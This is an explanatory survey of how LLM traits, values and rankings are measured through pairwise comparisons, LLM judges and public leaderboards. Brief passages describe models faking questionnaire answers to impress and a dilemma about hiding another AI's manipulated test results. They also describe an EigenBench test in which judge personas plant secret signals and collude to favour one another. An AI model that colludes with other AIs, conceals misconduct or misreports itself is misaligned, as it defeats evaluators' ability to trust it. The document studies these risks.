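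GPT-5.1's Creative average of 757 means that a typical Creative trait beats an average trait about 20% of the time. If coin flips replaced half of GPT-5.1's choices, that rate would rise to about 35%, for a score near 890. If coin flips replaced all of its choices, the score would be 1000, and GPT-5.1 would look more creative even though its writing was no more imaginative.

Choices could look random because the model ignores the instruction to choose, or because the judge can't tell which trait the model chose. The model may also fit the trait to the prompt, choosing "poetic" for a wedding toast and "precise" for a tax question. That would be a real feature of its character, but a different one from creativity.

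Repeating the same pair of traits with the same prompt would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that adapts to the prompt would make the same choice each time, while one that chooses at random would not. Another useful test would be to subtract 1000 from each model's Creative score and divide the result by the spread of that model's scores. If this ratio were about the same for every model, the "creative" group would differ from the other models only in spread.

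### What would a different list change?

Maiya and colleagues describe their list as a broad selection, not a complete one. It contains "warm", "blunt" and "sycophantic", but not "honest" or "candid". It also has many near-synonyms, such as "structured", "systematic" and "methodical".

Changing the list of traits would change the scores even if the model stayed the same. Suppose someone added 20 insults, such as "cruel" and "dishonest", and a model scored them 300 points below its average for the existing traits. Because the overall average is fixed at 1000, the score of every existing trait would rise by about 37 points. "Sycophantic" could also leave the bottom 15, because the insults would take the lowest places. Adding ten more synonyms for "structured" would push "poetic" down by up to ten places.

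The agreement between models also depends on the list. Much of the 0.763 correlation comes from traits that nearly any assistant would choose or avoid. Under the assumptions behind the table above, the same nine models would correlate at about 0.2 on a list of the 50 or so traits in the middle of the ranking, and close to 1 on a list of virtues and insults. Anyone claiming that frontier models share one personality therefore needs to justify this set of traits, for example by showing that it is a sample of the words users apply to chatbots.

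Comparing models on the same list of traits avoids part of this problem. "Poetic" falls 95 places between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the other traits on the list are the same for both. GPT-5.1 chose "poetic" less often relative to those traits, but we can't tell from the rank how much of the change came from a weaker preference for "poetic" and how much from stronger preferences for the others.

### Ranking values by choices in dilemmas

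*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks values instead of personality traits. Its method, LitmusValues, gives a model 3,000 dilemmas and has it choose between two actions in each. In one dilemma, another AI system has been manipulating its test results, but shutting it down would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model has to decide whether to hide the manipulation.

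Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, listed the values behind each action, and sorted those values into 16 classes such as Truthfulness, Care and Privacy. If a model chooses the honest report, Truthfulness beats the values behind the lie. Chiu and colleagues turn these results into Elo ratings, which average about 1000 for every model.

The model's choice is clear without a judge, but someone still has to decide which values it represents. In another dilemma about reporting on a possibly deceptive AI, the accurate report represents Protection, Professionalism and Truthfulness, while downplaying the risk represents Care and Protection. A model that chose the accurate report only for its truthfulness would also raise its rating for Professionalism. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated the match between values and actions 4.25 out of 5 on average.

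Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. The stated rankings correlated weakly and negatively with the rankings from the dilemmas (−0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude). Both models placed Privacy 14th when asked and 1st in the dilemmas. The two methods compared values under different conditions, since the questions covered every pair of values equally while the dilemmas covered whatever conflicts Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's choice of the word "sycophantic" as a measure of how it treats users.

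The rankings also depend on the situation. Across ten models, Privacy ranked 5.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, and Communication ranked 6.3 places lower. A set of dilemmas that involved more AI systems would therefore produce different rankings.

Ranks can also exaggerate differences between models. Chiu and colleagues contrast Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks Care third, with GPT-4.1, which ranks it tenth. Care's ratings in the two models are 1017 and 1000, which correspond to winning about 52% and 50% of comparisons against an average value. Gemini's ratings are all close together, so a small lead is enough for third place.

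#### Why "Care" seems to predict harm

Chiu and colleagues then compared the value ratings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests. Models with higher ratings for Privacy (a rank correlation of 0.51), Truthfulness (0.43) or Respect (0.40) tended to be safer. The correlation was negative for Care (−0.48), Learning (−0.49) and Sustainability (−0.55). Chiu and colleagues conclude that even a seemingly harmless value like Care can predict risky behaviour.

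This may hold as a prediction, but each model's 16 ratings have a constant total, so their covariances with any outside measure add up to zero. Chiu and colleagues report rank correlations, which need not follow this rule exactly, but the 16 correlations add up to −0.01. If safer models put more weight on privacy and truthfulness, some other values had to get negative correlations, whether or not they do any harm.

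If developers made a model more caring but increased its protectiveness of privacy by a larger amount, its Care rating could fall even as its behaviour became kinder and safer. To find out whether caring itself is risky, researchers would need a measure of care that doesn't go down when privacy goes up, such as how often a model offers help to a user in distress.

### Forced-choice questionnaires for language models

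Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave six models the kind of forced-choice test that psychologists use for people. They took 120 statements from a Big Five questionnaire and put them in groups of three, where the statements in each group differed by no more than two points on a ten-point scale of desirability. Each model ranked the three statements in a group by how well they described it, and also rated every statement separately from 1 to 7.

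Conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost level in the ratings, but conscientiousness was clearly ahead for most models in the forced choices. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings and much lower in the forced choices. Li and colleagues consider the lower figure closer to the truth because a language model has no social events to attend. However, the forced-choice scoring is ipsative, so extraversion may be low only because the models endorsed the other traits more.

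They also report that forced choices were more consistent than ratings for five of the six models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.923 on forced choices and 0.733 on ratings. But the two scores measure different things. The ratings score compares positively and negatively keyed statements about the same trait, and can fall to near zero. The forced-choice score measures how often a model keeps two statements in the same order when their positions change. It can't go below 0.5, and a model that ranked statements at random would score about 0.66.

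#### Matching statements more closely

Okada and colleagues matched the statements far more closely on desirability and scored the answers with a Thurstonian statistical model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated how desirable each statement was for an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. A computer then chose 30 pairs, each joining statements about two different traits, with an average gap in desirability of only 0.03. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties".

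The model answers with a number from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate), rather than just picking one. This records how strong the preference is, but not how accurate either statement is on its own.

Okada and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. The models answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression, both in the paired format and by rating the same 60 statements separately. The researchers measured faking as the average shift between the honest and best-impression answers, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts.

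With ordinary ratings, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. Matched pairs recovered the invented profiles somewhat less accurately, although most of the correlations stayed above 0.5. Okada and colleagues point out that the paired format collected half as many answers, which puts it at a disadvantage.

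The reduction in faking is impressive, but part of it may come from what matched pairs can't measure. Twelve of the 30 pairs combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one, and all twelve involve neuroticism, the only trait for which a low score is desirable. Reversing neuroticism into emotional stability gives every pair two statements with the same key, as Bürkner and colleagues' argument about equally desirable statements predicts.

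That makes it hard to detect when a model exaggerates all five desirable traits at once, as the models did in the ordinary ratings. If a model exaggerates its respect for others and its calm under pressure by the same amount, its answer to that pair stays the same. The small shifts may therefore mean that the models exaggerated less, or that they exaggerated all five traits about equally.

Okada and colleagues cite the recovery of the invented profiles as evidence that the paired format still measures personality. But the traits in those profiles correlate at 0.31 on average, with neuroticism reversed. By the formula for classical forced-choice scores, a test that completely lost each person's overall level could still correlate at about 0.74 with the true profiles. A better check would test whether the paired format can distinguish people who are high on every desirable trait from people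 who are low on all of them.

The matched pairs are a clear improvement for comparing one trait with another, since an instruction to impress barely changes the shape of the profile. But when models are compared on one trait, their scores also depend on which models are included. Okada and colleagues fitted a single scale to all nine models and both sets of instructions, with the average fixed at zero. If a tenth model with unusually agreeable answers were added, the agreeableness scores of the other nine would fall.

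## Experiments that rank language models on one trait

Chang and colleagues designed EigenBench to compare models on a trait such as kindness, which a ranking of traits within one model can't do. They also tested how adding new models to the pool changes the scores.

### How EigenBench scores kindness

EigenBench needs a pool of models, a set of scenarios and a "constitution", a written description of the trait. The constitution for kindness lists eight criteria, such as respect for the dignity of all beings. Most of the scenarios are open-ended questions from the forum r/AskReddit.

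Two models answer a scenario without seeing the constitution or knowing that anyone will judge them. Another model from the pool judges the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. It first reviews each answer separately against the constitution. It then rereads both answers along with its reviews and, for each criterion, picks one answer or declares a tie.

Judges may understand kindness differently, so Chang and colleagues don't fit a single strength for each model. They fit several numbers for each model, describing aspects of its behaviour, and several for each judge, describing how much weight the judge gives each aspect. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the logarithm of sᵢⱼ, which is model j's strength in the eyes of judge i. The chances that judge i prefers model j, prefers model k or declares a tie are then in the ratio

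sᵢⱼ : sᵢₖ : λᵢ√(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ)

where λᵢ is higher for judges who declare more ties.

The next step turns strengths into shares. For each judge, the method works out how often the judge would pick each model's answer as the best in the whole pool. These shares, written Tᵢⱼ, add up to 1 for each judge. A model's final share is a weighted average of the shares it gets from all N judges, and each judge's weight is its own final share:

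tⱼ = t₁T₁ⱼ + t₂T₂ⱼ + … + t_N T_Nⱼ

This looks circular, but only one set of final shares satisfies all the equations and adds up to 1. A computer finds it by giving every judge the same weight, calculating the shares, using them as new weights and repeating until nothing changes. The result goes onto an Elo-style scale:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N tⱼ)

In a pool of eight, a model with one-eighth of the total scores 1500, and a model with twice that share scores 1620.

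Because the shares add up to 1, the scores don't measure how kind the pool is as a whole. If all eight models were equally kind, or all equally cruel, the judges would have no reason to prefer any of them, and each would have a share of one-eighth and score 1500.

The size of the pool can also affect the gaps between models. When two answers tie for best, the method gives each model half the credit, and there are more chances to tie in a larger pool. Suppose one model is four times as strong as each of its identical rivals, and λ is 1 for every judge. The paper's formula for Tᵢⱼ then gives the strong model a lead of 147 points in a pool of four, 141 in a pool of six and 137 in a pool of eight.

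### Adding two Claude models

Chang and colleagues tested how the comparison pool affects scores by adding Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both to a pool of four models. They kept the average of the original four fixed by rescaling those models' shares to add up to 1 before converting them to Elo. The table gives the kindness scores.

| Pool | Grok 4 | GPT 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek v3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
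|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1501 | 1482 | 1564 | 1424 | – | – |
| With Haiku | 1499 | 1484 | 1565 | 1423 | 1427 | – |
| With Sonnet | 1486 | 1477 | 1575 | 1428 | – | 1530 |
| With both | 1478 | 1487 | 1574 | 1428 | 1420 | 1543 |

Chang and colleagues describe the original models' scores as relatively stable, while noting Grok 4's decline. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3, which stayed first and last among the four and moved by at most 11 points. But Grok 4 scored 19 points above GPT 4.1 in the smallest pool and 9 points below it in the largest, so which of the two ranks as kinder depends on the pool.

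The reversal could be chance. A lead of 19 points on the ordinary Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons, and the published results of this test don't include margins of error. In another of the paper's tests, five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same list of principles, and the standard deviation of a model's score across the five versions was as high as 16 points. If scores in this test vary about as much, a 28-point swing in the gap between two models would not be surprising.

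#### The newcomers' scores

Chang and colleagues also report that Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose when Claude 3.5 Haiku joined, and that Haiku's fell. Both changes seem to come from the formula. Sonnet's score in the table is 1530, the same as its unpinned score elsewhere in the paper for the pool of five that includes it, so the newcomers' scores in the table are apparently unpinned.

On the same scale as the original four, Sonnet would score about 1538 without Haiku and 1539 with it. Haiku would score about 1413 without Sonnet and 1416 with it. These changes are small, but adding a low-scoring model raises the other models' unpinned scores, and adding a high-scoring model lowers them.

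In the two sets of scores for the pool of five, GPT 4.1 and Grok 4 also appear to have swapped places, although Gemini and DeepSeek match to within a point after the adjustment for pinning. If the mistake is in the population test, GPT 4.1 overtook Grok 4 as soon as Sonnet joined, and Haiku made almost no difference. If the mistake is in the other set, GPT 4.1 moved ahead only when Sonnet and Haiku were both present. Either way, GPT 4.1 is ahead of Grok 4 in the pool of six.

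#### What could have caused the reversal?

Each newcomer both competed and judged. As a competitor, Sonnet gave the others a new opponent, which can change their order for the reasons in the section on theory. As a judge, it added another standard of kindness, and its high score gave that standard extra weight. The test can't separate these effects, but researchers could do so by having a new model judge without competing, and then compete without judging.

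### The same models in a pool of eight

Chang and colleagues' main ranking covers eight models, with about 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 scenarios. The eight are the pool of five plus Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Pinning the original four models in the same way makes the pools comparable.

| Model | Pool of four | Pool of five | Pool of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1564 | 1575 | 1554 |
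| GPT 4.1 | 1482 | 1477 or 1486 | 1492 |
| Grok 4 | 1501 | 1486 or 1477 | 1487 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1424 | 1428 | 1450 |

GPT 4.1 is again slightly ahead of Grok 4 in the pool of eight, but the spread changed more. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek was 140 points in the pool of four and about 148 in the pool of five, but only 104 in the pool of eight. The arithmetic of ties probably explains about 10 points of the drop. The rest must come from the new judges, the new opponents or sampling error.

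Changing the scenarios had a larger effect than changing the pool. With the same five models but prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations between volunteers and chatbots, Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 1530 to 1460. Grok 4 rose by 80 to 90 points, from near the bottom on the Reddit questions to almost level with Gemini.

Other results from EigenBench also depend on the pool, but less obviously. Chang and colleagues gave each of five models the same five personas, such as "taoist" and "corporate", and ranked the 25 combinations. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in shares and the underlying model for 21%. They take the model's 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That may be right, but the percentage depends on which personas they chose. With five nearly identical personas, the model's percentage would have been much larger.

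### Judges that are also competitors

In the pool of four, Gemini's share was 36% and DeepSeek's was 16%, so Gemini's verdicts counted more than twice as much as DeepSeek's. Chang and colleagues justify this by assuming that a model that behaves better by the constitution is also a better judge of it. They think this assumption is likely to hold for kindness but less likely to hold for a trait like plain speaking.

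They tested the method on graduate-level science questions by having 15 models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking disagreed with the models' actual test scores on only 12 of the 105 pairs. But knowing the answer to a physics question helps a judge assess other answers to it, while being kind may not help a model judge kindness. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models ranked one another on emotional intelligence. A model's score correlated only weakly with its qualities as a judge, such as giving the same verdict when the order of the replies was swapped.

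An invented example shows how a new judge can reverse an order. Suppose the pool contains only models A and B. As a judge, A gives 60% of its share to itself and 40% to B, while B divides its share equally. The final shares are 56% for A and 44% for B, a lead of 39 Elo points for A. Then C joins the pool. Every judge gives C 40%, and A and B divide the rest in the same proportions as before, but C strongly prefers B's style.

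| Judge | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 18% | 42% | 40% |

The final shares are now about 27% for A, 33% for B and 40% for C, so B leads A by 37 points. Neither A nor B has changed how it behaves or how it judges the other.

Judges in the same pool seem to have different ideas of kindness. Chang and colleagues also ranked 37 models, using 140,000 comparisons. Their predictions for comparisons left out of the fitting kept improving as they described each model and judge with more numbers, up to about 30 each. If all the judges had shared one idea of kindness, one number per model would have been enough.

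Weighting can also give the models under test a lot of influence. Chang and colleagues used EigenBench to check Maiya and colleagues' character training. The pool contained the original Llama 3.1 8B, a version trained to be "loving", a version instructed to be loving, and three other small models. The original scored 1426, the trained version 1573 and the instructed version 1579.

Keeping the original model in the pool was a good choice because it shows how far training moved the model. But the trained and instructed versions together had about 52% of the judging weight. If being loving also makes a model prefer the style of other loving models, both versions' scores would be too high.

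#### Changing only the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, isolated the judge's effect on the ranking, which EigenBench's population test could not do. They kept the same nine models and 4,000 pairs of the models' answers, and changed only the judge. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had already voted on them, so Han and Kim could compare each judge's ranking with one based on human votes.

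| Judge | Pairs of models in a different order from the human ranking, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 |

A random order would disagree with the human ranking on 18 pairs on average, so GPT-6 Luna's ranking was only slightly better than chance. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did, so larger samples alone would not remove it. GPT-6 Luna did not settle on the human preference in 16 of the 23 pairs that had a clear one, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

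A majority vote of all five judges disagreed with the human ranking on four pairs, twice as many as either of the two best judges alone. Han and Kim measured general preference, and a judge that disagrees with the voters isn't necessarily wrong. But if changing the judge can move that many models when the answers stay fixed, a new member of EigenBench's panel could plausibly change the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

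#### Judges that collude

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a group of models could cheat by colluding. They created personas that put a secret signal in their answers and were supposed to prefer any answer containing it, then added up to five of them to a pool of three ordinary personas. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew, and higher scores also gave them more weight as judges.

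The ordinary personas' scores barely changed, but Chang and colleagues measured them relative to the group's average, so the test could show changes among the three but not a fall they all shared. The colluders also didn't always follow the instruction to prefer their own kind. Chang and colleagues expect that a majority of colluders would take over the top of the ranking if the instruction were more forceful.

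### Self-ratings and human judges

There are no correct answers to check trait scores against, so Chang and colleagues compared the scores with two other sources. The first was self-ratings, in which each of the eight models rated itself from 1 to 7 on every criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Grok 4 gave themselves the maximum 7.00 for kindness, although Grok 4 ranked only sixth. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and ranked third.

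The rank correlation between self-ratings and EigenBench scores is about 0.4 for kindness, slightly negative for conservatism, and close to zero for deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature for its own sake. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but the self-ratings look like the weaker measure. The models rated themselves at 6.7 on average for kindness, 6.1 for conservatism and 6.2 for deep ecology, which suggests that they tend to agree with whatever a statement says. Meyer and colleagues found a similar tendency in personality questionnaires.

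The other source was seven people, including some of the paper's authors, who each compared pairs of answers on about 50 scenarios using the same eight criteria. Chang and colleagues calculated each person's and each model's shares for the eight competitors. To compare two judges, they added up the differences between the judges' shares, so that 0 means identical shares and 2 is the maximum. This total averaged 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. Chang and colleagues concluded that models match human judgments about as closely as people match one another's.

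The paper's figure for the average difference between two people is probably too low, because the formula averages over all 49 combinations of seven people, including each person with themselves, where the difference is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average is about 0.37, and the models would be closer to a typical person than another person is. That favours EigenBench, but it may be partly due to noise in each person's shares, which are based on only about 400 verdicts.

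A difference of 0.31 is also large for this pool. The final EigenBench shares differ by only 0.19 in total from the equal shares that eight equally kind models would get. The check shows that models disagree with people no more than people disagree with each other, but there could still be a lot of disagreement about which model is kindest. People also declared ties much more readily than the models did, so they may often have seen no difference worth recording.

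In Zhao and colleagues' human study, 102 people judged nine of the models' answers to emotional dilemmas. The raters agreed with one another only 51.9% of the time, yet the ranking from their combined votes correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from the 20 models' votes. Averaging can produce a fairly stable order even when individual judgments are very noisy.

### Using one opponent for every model

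Comparing every pair among twenty models means testing 190 pairs, so many researchers compare each model only with one fixed model, called a baseline. Each model's score then depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

In a trial run, Zhao and colleagues first used an older model, GPT-4-0613, as the baseline. It lost very often, probably because its replies averaged 173 words when the instructions suggested up to 250. This inflated the other models' scores and made it hard to tell the best ones apart.

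The Elo formula predicts this. Suppose A leads B by 100 points. Against a baseline halfway between them, A wins 57% of comparisons and B wins 43%. Against a baseline 500 points lower, A wins 96% and B wins 93%, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about five times as many comparisons as with the halfway baseline.

The researchers switched the baseline to Qwen-1.5-32B, which had finished mid-table in the trial run. This separated the scores much better, but a larger model from the same family, Qwen-1.5-110B, unexpectedly came first, ahead of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect "successor bias", in which a larger model that writes much like its smaller relative, but slightly better, may beat that relative more often than its general quality would suggest. They did not repeat the full experiment with another baseline, so this remains a guess.

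Comparing every model with a single baseline also makes it impossible to test the Bradley-Terry model. With 20 models, one of them the baseline, there are 19 win rates and 19 score gaps to estimate, so the formula fits perfectly however the judges vote. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted win rates are therefore perfectly consistent and probably differ from what direct comparisons would show.

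### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' verdicts were consistent with one another. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a set used to compare how well chatbots follow instructions. They counted the verdicts on three models' answers to a prompt as non-transitive if no ranking of the three, with ties allowed, could produce them.

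One study examined four groups of three models. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every group.

Most of these cases involved a tie, such as when the judge preferred A to B and B to C but rated A and C as equal. When Xu and colleagues stopped treating near-even verdicts as ties, the rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and to 2.0% or less for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They suggest that the weaker judge avoids contradictions here partly because it follows other fixed biases instead of quality. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself.

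Much of this inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge reads the answers. For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 68 prompts. On 67 of them, at least one of its preferences changed when the order was reversed. Newer judges are still somewhat sensitive to order. In Han and Kim's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in both orders for 89% of pairs, and GPT-6 Luna did so for 79%.

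Asking a judge to reason before choosing can make its verdicts more or less consistent. When Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo, it became less sensitive to the order of the answers, but the number of prompts with non-transitive verdicts rose from 68 to 153. Chang and colleagues had better results with five small models judging kindness. When each model reviewed the answers separately before comparing them, the share of triples with a cycle fell from 5–15% to 3–6%. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

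How often cycles occur also depends on the quality being judged. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, cycles made up 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one, because eight summaries make 56 triples and a single cycle is enough to count the document. For fluency, one judge produced a cycle in two-thirds of the documents. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judge had little difference to detect. Cycles could also be common for a trait like politeness if every chatbot in the pool is about equally polite.

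*Who can we trust?* (2026) lists several other studies that found cycles in the verdicts of language models. These cycles tend to disappear when the verdicts are averaged. When Xu and colleagues combined all the prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts produced no cycles among 20 models, but the win rates still didn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. As a competitor, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus in 68% of comparisons. Under the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus in 68%, but it won 72%.

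### Changing the baseline

Small misfits like that one can change a ranking when models are close. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank between any two rankings. They attribute these changes in rank to non-transitive verdicts, but some would happen even with a perfectly consistent judge. A very strong or very weak baseline leaves only small differences between the other models' win rates, so chance can decide their order.

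Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 22 models as baselines, five newer judges and 750 prompts from Arena-Hard, or about 866,000 comparisons in total. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking that used Gemma 3 27B as the baseline ordered 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the ranking based on every comparison. The ranking that used o3, the strongest model in the pool, ordered 21 pairs differently.

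o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparing the others with o3 on those prompts did not show which of them was better. Very weak baselines caused the same problem because they often lost to every other model. The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the best baseline with the worst lowered the rank correlation with human votes by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Replacing the best judge with the worst lowered it by 0.18 when every pair of models was compared.

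A mid-ranked baseline is therefore the better choice, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a model is "mediocre" only relative to a pool. If stronger models join, the old baseline moves towards the bottom of the ranking and becomes less useful. A researcher measuring warmth would also need a baseline of middling warmth, which may not be a model of middling ability.

#### Comparing every pair

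Xu and colleagues recommend dropping the baseline, comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This brought the ranking slightly closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval, which compares every model with a single baseline and corrects for judges' preference for long answers, ordered 17 of 190 pairs differently from the human ranking. Comparing every pair, with the same correction, reduced that to 13. The length correction made a much bigger difference, since AlpacaEval ordered 35 pairs differently without it.

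To limit the number of comparisons, they also propose a tournament in which each new model first meets a random opponent and then the opponents closest to its current score. The twentieth model to join would face five opponents instead of 19. In their tests without the length correction, the tournament worked almost as well as comparing every pair.

Comparing every pair of models prevents one badly chosen opponent from distorting the ranking, but adding a model still changes the average win rates that determine the order. If a developer entered five versions of the same chatbot, that chatbot's style would have five times the influence on every other model's score.

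## Public leaderboards as models join and leave

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has the largest record of a changing comparison pool. It has been adding and retiring language models since 2023. According to Arena, its visitors had cast over 3 million votes and evaluated more than 400 public models by May 2025. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists additions to its leaderboards on 22, 23 and 24 October 2026.

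Visitors pick whichever of two anonymous answers they think is better, so these votes measure overall preference rather than a trait. One visitor may prefer an answer because it is correct and another because it is flattering, and the site records the same vote for both.

A model's rank can change while the model stays the same. Some changes are noise, which would disappear with enough votes. Others arise because old and new models were never on the site together, so the gap between them has to be estimated through other models. But if a single strength score per model can't reproduce all the win rates, the ranking depends on which models are in the pool, however many people vote.

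### Noise in a crowded ranking

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top model beat the model in 20th place only 58% of the time. That is a lead of about 56 Elo points, or an average of 3 points per place, so a small error in a score can move a model several places.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya Vision 8B, to LMArena without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena is right about the scores. Each had a margin of about 21 points either way, and two identical models with margins that wide would differ by 17 points or more in over a quarter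 of such tests. But anyone who read only the ranks would have thought one copy was better, because it ranked five places higher. The site now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst ranks the margins of error allow.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, kept the pool fixed and looked for the votes that most affected the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. That version had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect, so the result mainly shows how close the two leading models were.

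On MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert judges and better prompts make its ranking more robust. It also compares only six models, which leaves more room for large gaps between them.

### Near-copies of a model

A developer can take advantage of noise by submitting the same model more than once. Each copy gets its own votes, and the developer can advertise whichever copy ranks higher. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If each copy's score has a standard error of 10 points, the better of two copies will score about 6 points too high on average. If adjacent models on the leaderboard are 3 points apart, that moves the model up about two places.

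Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026. They treated those scores as the true strengths, assumed the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right, and generated new votes at each leaderboard's usual rate. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding.

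A copy also gives the other models a new opponent, which can raise or lower their scores. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many votes per pair. With unlimited votes, the two copies would get the same score and the developer would gain nothing. The advantage in these simulations therefore comes entirely from noise, because they assume the Bradley-Terry model holds.

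They propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. If a developer submits two copies of a model, the second-ranked copy can't score above the first, so a second copy that scores higher by chance no longer helps. But a developer that ranks its models in the wrong order can lower a good model's score.

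Developers can also test several versions privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. In their simulations, this selection raised the best score by 50 points or more, but LMArena objected that the figure depended on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the versions would differ. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade as new votes came in.

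The two estimates partly measure different things. New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but if one version really appeals more to voters, its advantage will last. Under the policy described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that the site tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it collects enough votes after release.

### When models leave

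Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models and found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of them to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included about 88% of the models with downloadable weights and 80% of the proprietary ones.

The site also showed some active models much more often than others. Between January and March 2025, the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Some of the authors work at Cohere, a developer that believed the site was showing one of its models too rarely.

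LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has recorded retirements in a public list since June 2025. It may drop a model from the leaderboard a month after the model becomes unavailable because, it says, accurate rankings rely on live comparisons.

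#### Missing links between old and new models

Arena publishes its full leaderboard history and suggests using it to chart the scores of the top five models since May 2023. Most of the models on such a chart never competed with each other. A model from 2023 might be connected to one from 2026 only through a chain of comparisons, in which it was compared with a model from 2024 that was later compared with one from 2025.

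If no votes connect two groups of models, the gap between the groups is unknown. Adding 500 points to every model's score in one group would fit the votes just as well. The site gives one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a fixed rating, but this helps only if a chain of votes connects that model to the current ones.

Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with seven models and 2,000 votes. The ranking closely matched the true order when most pairs of models were compared, but it misplaced four of the seven models when only certain pairs were allowed. This shows what would happen to a badly connected leaderboard, but it doesn't show that Arena is badly connected. Many models stay on Arena for months and are compared with both older and newer models.

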